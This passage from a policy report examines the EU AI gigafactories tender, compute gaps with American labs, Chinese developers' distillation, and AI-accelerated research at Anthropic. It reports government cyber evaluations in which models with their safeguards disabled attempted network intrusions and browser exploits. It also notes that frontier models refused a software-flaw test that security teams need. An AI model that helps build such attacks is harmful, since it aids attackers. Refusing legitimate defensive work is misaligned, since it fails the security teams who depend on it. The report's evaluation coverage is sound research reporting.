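Aleph Alpha had already left the large-model race, so the bloc did not really give up the 0.35% figure. Buyers need to know which kind of merged company Cohere will become. Scheer has promised a counterweight for organisations that refuse to hand control "to a single provider or jurisdiction", according to Channel Post MEA's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha Join Forces to Deliver Secure, Customizable AI Solutions*. On signing the final agreement, Cohere (2026) also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". These safeguards would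 be most useful if they let the Berlin operation keep serving customers when the Toronto one could not, and vice versa. Without that, a ministry that wants protection from a cut-off should treat Cohere as one supplier exposed to two governments, and keep a contract with another supplier.

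## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The EU wants to help finance large computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories, and let many developers and other customers rent time on them, whereas Japan and South Korea give public computing power to developers they have chosen. By early December 2026 the EU had passed the necessary law and invited bids, but it had not chosen any builders and no site existed.

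### From four sites to seven

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the plan in Paris in February 2025. A €20 billion fund was to support four sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In April the Commission raised the number of sites to as many as five and asked who might build them. It received 76 replies proposing 60 sites in 16 countries, according to *AI Gigafactories Consultations* by EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, which runs the programme. The respondents expected to buy at least three million chips in total, the news site BeBeez reported, but their replies were not binding.

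The Commission had planned to invite formal bids in late 2025. The legal basis, Council Regulation 2026/150, came into force only in January 2026, and the invitation followed on 30 July. It provides for seven sites in two sizes, on terms set out in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
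| Minimum at full size (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money available now, per site | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Possible later EU money, per site | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Most of the sites can therefore be smaller than those announced in 2025. The minimums are also set in H100 equivalents rather than actual chips. Each Nvidia GB300 counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents, so a large site could reach its full required size with 40,000 GB300s, and a medium one could open with 10,000, which is fewer than Mistral has bought.

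The bidding deadline has moved three times. Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and the deadline moved to 3 December. The lack of bids is weak evidence of poor demand, since bidders for large contracts often file at the last moment. EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished budgeting for their share, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November, it extended the deadline for the large sites to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

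The Commission still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027. They will then have up to 18 months after signing a contract to open their gigafactories. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, but after these delays autumn 2028 is more likely. The expansion to full size depends on the next EU budget and can take another year, so it will probably not finish before 2029.

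### Who pays, who owns and who can use the sites

The Commission puts the total investment at about €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets and the rest from private investors. Most of this is not guaranteed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The EU has €1 billion available now, which national governments must at least match, so the firm public commitment is about €2 billion. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating.

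The EU's contribution to each site cannot exceed 17% of the cost of its computing equipment. To draw the full €5 billion, builders would therefore have to spend more than €29 billion on equipment, and they must also pay for the buildings and running costs.

Governments will pay nothing towards a site until it opens, and will then pay over five years. The regulation allowed them either to pay part of the construction cost upfront or to promise to buy computing time later, but the tender uses only the second method, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future. Builders therefore have to raise the capital themselves, although a guaranteed customer should make it easier to borrow.

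Consortia will own and run the sites. The Spanish consortium, for example, consists of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. A company or public body controlled from within the EU must lead each consortium, but other members may come from any OECD country, including the United States, Japan and Canada.

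Researchers, public bodies and smaller companies will use the computing time that governments buy. The consortium can sell the rest commercially, including to American cloud companies. Those companies may run their share outside the tender's sovereignty conditions, but their users must still pass security screening. Open Future's main criticism is that the customers large enough to fill these sites will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. To address this, the tender only requires operators to plan to widen their customer base over time.

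The public share is also small for training large models. At a large site, the EU and national governments would initially spend €400 million over five years, or about $91 million a year. The rental prices assumed for Mistral's chips come to about $1.60 per H100-hour, at which that sum would keep 6,500 H100 equivalents running all year. At 35% efficiency they could perform:

6,500 × 31.5 million seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations.

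That is about four times the central estimate for Mistral's Large 4, but below the 10^26 threshold used earlier to identify frontier-scale training. Reaching it would also require all other users to give up their time, although the tender initially reserves 40% of the public time at large sites, and 50% at medium ones, for ready-made services such as document analysis and access to existing models.

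### Separate support for models

The EU also supports model development directly, on a much smaller scale. In 2024 four companies, including Multiverse Computing, won the Large AI Grand Challenge and shared €1 million and eight million hours of chip time on EU supercomputers. By comparison, Large 4 took 5.8 million chip-hours on newer chips that are several times faster. In a second competition in 2026, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the EU asked for an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, to be trained on the same public supercomputer network.

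OpenEuroLLM is a project by about 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models in European languages. Its budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU, is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the leading training run of 2025. Such projects train researchers and improve AI in languages that American companies may neglect, but they cannot pay for a frontier model.

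The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, which helped lead Mistral's September funding round, may do more for an AI provider than the gigafactory programme. Mistral can spend the money on staff, data and failed experiments, which the programme doesn't pay for.

### The programme beside one American site

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that absorbed xAI. Elon Musk said its first batch would be 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. Each of those chips is worth more than two H100s, so the batch would be well above the gigafactories' combined minimum of 600,000 H100 equivalents.

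Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the American site of that name had about 1.11 million H100 equivalents in August 2026. Together, all seven gigafactories would have a fifth as much computing power at opening and 54% as much at their minimum full size. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.82 million H100 equivalents in early 2027, before any European builder is likely to have started work.

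Judged by power or money, the EU is planning roughly one Colossus 2, spread over seven sites and finished about three years later. Colossus 2 uses 946 MW and cost about $35.8 billion. The seven sites must be able to supply 930 MW, and the EU plan comes to €30 billion, or about $34 billion. These minimums may understate what bidders will build, since some want to exceed them by a wide margin. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists a French consortium, AION, that plans 200 MW and 288,000 H100 equivalents. It would get no extra EU money for the additional chips.

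Other American companies have sites of similar size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana first, at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, third, at 824 MW. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That pace may slow, because a single site eventually becomes too hard to supply with power, but even then targets fixed in 2026 will look much smaller by 2029.

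In November 2026, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed that Europe have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The gigafactories would also leave Europe far short of that goal. If the EU has about 850,000 of the world's 17.1 million H100 equivalents, as estimated earlier, adding 600,000 would raise its share from 5% to about 8%. Reaching 15% would require adding about two million, even if no other country added any.

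Other countries will add chips quickly. A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to speed up private construction of data centres too. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says the act should triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. That means doubling every three to four and a half years. AI computing power worldwide is doubling every nine months, which is far faster, even allowing for more efficient chips.

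### Why seven sites are not one training cluster

Chips training one model have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. Each group calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the model's error on its examples. The groups then average their changes, update their copies and start the next step, so every group has to wait for the slowest.

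Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the update to each parameter takes two bytes. Each site would have to send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every step, which would take 16 seconds over a fibre link carrying one trillion bits a second. If the calculation took ten seconds and could not overlap with the transfer, the chips would be idle more than 60% of the time. Inside one building, thousands of short links share the same traffic and can finish in about a second.

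Engineers can reduce this loss by buying faster links or exchanging results less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. This cuts the traffic several hundredfold, though it can make each training step less effective. Google trains models across several data centres (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), but it controls all the buildings, chips and software.

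The gigafactories will have up to seven owners, who may choose different chips and will have sold much of their computing time to other customers. A developer that wanted to use all the sites at once would have to negotiate with each owner. Even within a single site, the tender requires the operator to provide one undivided block of chips for a large public training run only "on a best-efforts basis", so an operator that had promised the same chips to another customer, such as a bank, could refuse.

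American sites are also shared. For example, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. The largest block of computing power that one developer can get for months at a time matters more than the number of users. An entire large gigafactory, with 100,000 H100 equivalents at 35% efficiency, could perform 10^26 operations in 33 days and match the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in about five and a half months. That could be useful to a European developer, but Grok 4 came out in 2025. If earlier trends held, the largest training run of about 2027 could use 2.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

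### American chips and European power

The tender encourages builders to use European chips in the expansion phase if good enough ones exist, but the first chips will almost certainly be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winners get them.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides for bidders, says that builders that buy American processors must comply with any American restrictions on how the gigafactory uses them. Yet the tender itself says that the core infrastructure should be immune from foreign laws that reach into the EU. A consortium can keep its data and staff under European law, but its American chips would still be subject to US export conditions.

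An American embargo would do the most damage during the expansion. If it came after the sites had opened at their minimum size, the remaining 380,000 H100 equivalents might never arrive. Europe's control of chip-making machines could help deter an embargo, but the programme does not depend on using that control.

The EU's reliance on foreign companies is common. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in its *Sovereign AI Index* (April 2026) that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, most often an American one. That share does not measure how much control the foreign partners have. A partner that runs a data centre every day gives its home government quite different powers over the centre than one that sold it chips once.

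Expensive electricity is a smaller handicap for the EU's gigafactories than the price gap suggests. According to a Commission report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. If power cost €60 per megawatt-hour in the United States and €150 in Europe, a 150 MW site running all year, which uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours, would cost €118 million more to power in Europe. The tender's estimate for setting up a gigafactory is at least €4–5 billion, or about €900 million a year over five years. The extra electricity cost would add about 13% to that annual figure, which would hurt an operator competing on price but would not stop a government that wanted the capacity for security.

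Getting connected to the grid may be harder. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs, such as Frankfurt and Dublin, wait seven to ten years on average for a connection. To meet an 18-month deadline, bidders therefore need sites that already have power. A consortium led by Nokia has picked one beside an EU supercomputer at Kajaani in Finland, according to Lockwood.

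American builders have sometimes avoided the wait by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI says xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. The company had built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days. A European consortium that also used gas turbines would probably lose points, because the tender scores bids on sustainability. Even an 18-month build would be fairly quick by European standards, but the EU will have spent about two years choosing builders before construction starts.

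### What shared computing can do for developers

The best argument for the programme is that it lets developers rent chips they could not afford to buy. Buying 100,000 H100 equivalents would cost about $3.2 billion at Colossus 2's cost per unit. Renting them for the 33 days needed for 10^26 operations would cost about $127 million at the price assumed above. Mistral, Cohere and a new company could take turns on the same machines, and the operator would spread the fixed cost among them. This is one of the few ways to support several providers without paying for several sets of chips. Developers from other allied countries could also benefit because, according to the slides, users can come from the same countries that can join a consortium.

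Renting gigafactory capacity is less useful for work other than the training run itself. A developer needs chips all year for experiments and for serving its customers, and it can already rent those from cloud companies. The gigafactories would add capacity that an American company cannot withdraw. *Built for Purpose?*, a study of likely demand by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, advises the sites to distinguish themselves from commercial clouds through the services they offer. That makes commercial sense, but it would steer the sites towards helping many smaller firms use AI, and those firms seldom need 100,000 chips at once.

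The programme is dispersed for political reasons, although critics are right that this makes it worse for training. Each government's matching money goes to the site on its own territory, and EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Ten governments are offering to host one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. France has signed up for a medium site and pledged €100 million. A single site with all 600,000 H100 equivalents would be far better for training, but nine of those ten governments would have to pay for computing power in another country, and the host could cut off their access.

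The EU could get much of the benefit of a single site by buying more training capacity in its later contracts. The split between training platforms and ready-made services is fixed only for the first contracts. The later public money, €8 billion including the national share, would pay for about 130,000 H100 equivalents running all year at today's assumed prices, and more if prices fall. If used entirely for training, they would provide nearly three times as much computing each year as was used to train Grok 4. At any one large site, however, the money would pay for only about 26,000 H100 equivalents, so governments would have to take turns, with each site giving one developer several months' worth of public time at once. Governments would also need the operators' firm agreement, which the present tender does not require.

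## What catching up has cost Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta, xAI and Amazon have far more computing power than any allied developer, yet all three still trail OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Moonshot, a Chinese company with far fewer chips, is about as close to the leaders as Meta is. The EU's gigafactories would ease a shortage of computing power, but these cases suggest that more computing power may not be enough to catch up.

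### Three rich latecomers

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers when they came out in April 2025. Meta responded by paying about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and putting Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had also offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay on what a frontier laboratory would cost the middle powers, puts Meta's offers to senior researchers at $5–8 million a year.

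Meta did not lack chips either. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in January 2025 that it would have more than 1.3 million AI processors by the end of the year. Its capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, slightly more than the whole gigafactory plan (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). For the full year, Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion, about twice as much as in 2025. Catching up accounts for only part of this, because Meta also needs chips to select posts and advertisements for billions of users.

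Meta's spending brought quick results. In September 2026, about 15 months after the hiring campaign began, its Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, though only Meta's partners could use it (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

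Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the version of the index that relies mostly on private tests, on which Meta looked weaker. The table draws on that announcement and two from November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (both Artificial Analysis, 2026), and adds Mistral's score for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
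|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 |
| Large 4 | Mistral | 26 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above all of these. Meta offers another version of Muse Wonder, called Muse Wonder Full, only to subscribers to its coding tool, so its best model may score higher than Muse Wonder's 44. Meta has done better at making AI cheap. Its small model, Muse Ember, costs $0.14 per task on the index, about a fifteenth as much as Large 4, and scores ten points higher.

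xAI reached the frontier faster than Meta and then fell back. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and Grok 4 was among the best models in the world when it came out in July 2025. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index and Google was sixth with 50 points, so xAI's best model can have scored no more than that. xAI had also lost half of its twelve founders by February 2026.

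xAI now rents its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Leicht. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice the projected cost of a leading training run in 2028. Leicht takes the deal as a sign that companies near the frontier see no business case for being second-best. It does suggest that the chips were worth more to a company with a better model and more customers. But xAI's parent company still trains on some of its own chips, and a landlord with that income can afford to try again.

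Amazon is the latest of the three to make a serious attempt. It designs AI chips, has released its own models since 2023 and said in February that it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Yet Ergo, the open-weight model it released in December 2026, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag partly reflects Amazon's priorities, since it has less need to lead than Meta does because it owns part of Anthropic and runs data centres for it.

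Spending got these companies chips, data and a place in the second rank, but not a lasting lead. Abecassis and colleagues blamed Meta's earlier troubles on the lack of a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta has since hired many such people and is still well behind, so pay alone was not enough. Leicht describes continuing internal strife at Meta's laboratory. The leaders also kept improving, and OpenAI's best score rose by five points within five weeks of Muse Wonder's launch. Moonshot's result suggests that an allied laboratory with a tenth of Meta's budget could do better than Meta if it had a better team, but no government can count on that when it sets the budget.

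### What a training cost of a few million dollars covers

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best at what looked like a tiny cost. The figure most people quoted was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

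2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek said its published cost for the training run left out earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 chips for just under two months. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, in servers costing about $1.6 billion. Spread over four years, the servers alone would cost $400 million a year, about 70 times the published figure.

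Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has a similar history. CNBC reported in November 2025 that it had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's founders replied that the number was not official and that research and experiments made up much of the real cost. The number is believable for a final run. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

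6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

At 35% efficiency, H800 chips would need about 2.4 million hours for this, which would cost $4.8 million at $2 an hour.

Leicht calls such figures "wildly misleading" as a guide to what a laboratory needs, for three reasons. A developer must also pay for the experiments that show which final run is worth doing. It needs computing power for the coding agents that now do much of its research. And training has become much more expensive since 2025, especially the reinforcement learning that follows the initial run. American spending fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a small part of it on the final runs of the models it released.

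Even so, a few hundred million dollars a year is far less than Meta spends. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. An allied company can buy those chips, so its first problem would be paying for them.

### How far behind the Chinese developers are

By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December. Open-weight models look further behind on private tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12. The larger gap probably existed before the new tests revealed it.

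The best evidence on a security task comes from two exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly ran in July 2026 on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Large 4.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven of ten.

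The other exercise asked models to turn each of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The most serious attacks make the target run code of the attacker's choice. The leading American models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3 got further through the earlier stages than GLM-5.2, the best open model of the previous month, and scored 32% overall against GLM-5.2's 24%.

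The comparison favours the American models in one respect, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get less help from them than these results imply. The simulated network also had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. The results are preliminary because the testers could run only a few exercises, given how Moonshot was hosting the model.

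AISI has also measured the lag in months, by finding the older closed model that each open model matches. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older, and on the simulated network it matched a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network than a model seven months older. Both did better than the open models of 2025, which had trailed by six to ten months.

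This narrowing may not last. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Three months later, Kimi K3 completed none of the V8 attacks, which suggests that open developers had not yet made a similar jump.

### How much they owe to distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely use it to make small models from their own large ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors. If Chinese developers stay close to American models mainly by distilling them, an allied company that obeyed those terms could not expect to stay as close.

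There is good evidence that some Chinese developers collect the outputs of rival models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but it can also see the account records.

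The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. This makes sense if American companies block most requests for attack code, leaving a developer who distills their models with little of it to copy. But writing exploits may also just be hard, and a company with fewer chips may fall behind on hard tasks first.

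One argument against giving distillation most of the credit is that it supplies relatively little data. At 5,000 tokens each, Moonshot's exchanges would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the number used in Kimi K2's initial training. Copied answers also don't supply that initial training, the model's design or the software that keeps thousands of chips busy. Developers elsewhere have borrowed DeepSeek's published designs, so ideas flow in both directions. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but accepts that the web pages it collected contained some.

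The volume of copied data is a poor measure of its influence, however, because a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks in the last stage of training, which needs far less data than earlier stages. DeepSeek used only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours on that stage. A few billion well-chosen tokens from a better model could make a big difference there. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied material, and no Chinese developer has published such a comparison.

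Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months but doesn't account for the underlying ability. An allied follower should then expect to catch up more slowly than Moonshot unless it makes up the difference with more chips or better data. It could instead distil Chinese models where their licences allow it, but it would probably stay behind the model it was copying. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so a company would have to check the terms.

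### Whether a fast follower is worth having

Leicht argues that allies have no strategic reason to build a developer that stays some months behind the frontier. If the US government keeps the best models for itself and a few favoured buyers, the follower's model will be too weak for the purposes that matter, and the follower won't be able to see what it is trying to match. If the best models stay on sale, allies can buy them and spend the savings on putting AI to use.

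Leicht grants that followers slightly weaken American companies' bargaining power, keep sensitive data at home and let users retrain models without restriction. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but not make them the purpose of a large joint project.

The argument is strongest when a government restricts models by capability. During the June 2026 controls, a follower's model about as good as Opus 4.8 would have added almost nothing, because Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. The same would be true of any rule that restricted only the most capable models.

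It is weaker when the restriction depends on who the customer is. If Washington cut off one country entirely after a trade dispute, that country would lose the older American models along with the new ones. A follower would then replace much of what the country had lost. Leicht's two cases don't cover this situation, in which the frontier stays open to everyone except the buyer who needs it.

Some restrictions also limit what customers can use a model for. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused the software-flaw test on which the preview of Large 4 scored highest. A security team that buys a frontier model may therefore be unable to use it for such work. American companies sometimes give vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, but the companies decide who qualifies.

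Many buyers don't need the newest model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks. Prices for a given level of ability also fall fast. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches the score of its earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. For a tax office that reads forms with last year's model, a follower's equivalent would be good enough during an embargo. Leicht could reply that a Chinese open model the office had already downloaded would be just as good. That argument applies only to buyers who trust such models, so the case for an allied follower in ordinary office work depends heavily on how many buyers don't trust them.

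Cyber defence is harder to classify because the ability a defender needs depends on what attackers have. Criminals can download the best open models, which by AISI's measure are four to seven months behind the frontier. If the bloc's follower is ten to twelve months behind, as Large 4 probably is on broad tests, a defender who relies on it could face attackers with a better model. A follower used for cyber defence would have to keep at least as close to the frontier as the Chinese companies do, and even then it would offer little protection against a state with its own frontier models.

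Leicht's dilemma also depends on governments knowing which kind of world they are in. But they have to decide years ahead, because nobody can assemble a team and a cluster after a cut-off has begun. The invented figures used earlier give a rough value for this insurance. If losing every frontier model would cost the bloc $100 billion, a second provider under another government would be worth about $3.7 billion a year. A follower that prevented only half of the loss would be worth about $1.85 billion a year, close to the roughly $2 billion that Mistral's shareholders have put in each year since 2023.

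On those numbers, a follower roughly pays for itself before it earns anything from customers. It is worth much less if free models would already prevent most of that loss. If free models would save 40% of the $100 billion and an allied follower would save 50%, the follower adds only 10%, or $370 million a year. A government deciding whether to support a follower should therefore find out which of its essential services would refuse to run a Chinese model, and how much they would lose without an alternative.

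### When AI speeds up the leaders' research

All of this assumes that a follower can avoid falling further behind. Leicht doubts it, because the leading companies increasingly use their own unreleased models to do research, and a follower has only weaker ones. A report from November 2026 lends some support to this view.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

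The factor of two is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did so to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). If Anthropic is right, it has methods that followers lack and would benefit from.

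Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability grows with training compute and with better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Methods in turn come from people's work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

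speed of improvement ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments).

If experiments stay the same, the labour term has to grow by a factor of four to nine, which is the square of two to three. Cotra estimates a factor of about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as a company uses them up. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar figure of about twelve.

By the same formula, a small developer with equally productive researchers but a tenth of the leader's computing for experiments would find new methods at √0.1, or about 32%, of the leader's speed. In the past, followers made up for this by copying methods that the leaders published or that researchers took with them when they changed jobs. Followers can do less of this as the leaders keep more of their methods secret.

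To see how faster research could change the gap, suppose a follower is twelve months behind when the leader's research speed doubles. The capability gap below is in months of progress at the old speed, and the lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current ability.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps its old speed: lag | 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |
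| Follower keeps its old speed: capability gap | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Follower also doubles its speed: lag | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Follower also doubles its speed: capability gap | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the follower doesn't speed up, its lag in months stays the same for a year while the capability gap doubles. The lag doesn't change because the follower spends that year repeating progress the leader made at the old speed. A government that watched only the usual estimates of lag would learn that the gap was widening a year late.

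Estimates based on public models may also miss the change because they exclude unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic shows up clearly only when analysts include models it has not released. So the gap between what followers have and what the leaders use internally could be growing, even though AISI measured a narrowing in mid-2026.

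Revenue growth could widen the gap further. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows 2- to 3.5-fold a year. Leaders whose revenue grows faster than that cost can buy more computing for both experiments and training, while a follower selling to a smaller market needs other funding to match them.

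But faster research might also help followers, as the lower half of the table shows, if they can get good coding agents. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models, and thinks its competitors may do the same. An allied follower could buy agents from whichever American company was still willing to sell them, but that would restore the dependence on American companies that the follower was meant to end. Otherwise, it could run the best open model available, but its research tools would then be several months behind those at Anthropic or OpenAI.

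## Designs for a laboratory shared by several democracies

A single allied developer may be unable to keep up with the leaders, so some researchers want several democracies to pool their money, chips and scientists in one laboratory. Four proposals describe how this could work, three without the United States and one with it in charge.

### Who would join and who would decide

The oldest design is an American-led partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and large Western technology companies, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) calls for middle powers to combine their existing companies and public laboratories, as European countries did to build airliners. The November 2025 plan from Abecassis and colleagues leaves most details to the founding members. Leicht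 wrote his design days after the June 2026 order, and says readers may take it either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Who owns the models | How members get access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States and allies in Europe and East Asia, plus Canada and Australia | The US government, after consulting the others | Not settled, though companies could profit | Online, or as weights licensed to a body in each country; the United States has the most access |
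| Tan and colleagues | Ten named countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK, and others | Company managers, on commercial grounds | Each country's company or laboratory owns the version it adapts | One shared online service, plus national versions in local data centres |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Any group of middle powers | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states | The founders choose | Probably by licence, perhaps in proportion to contributions |
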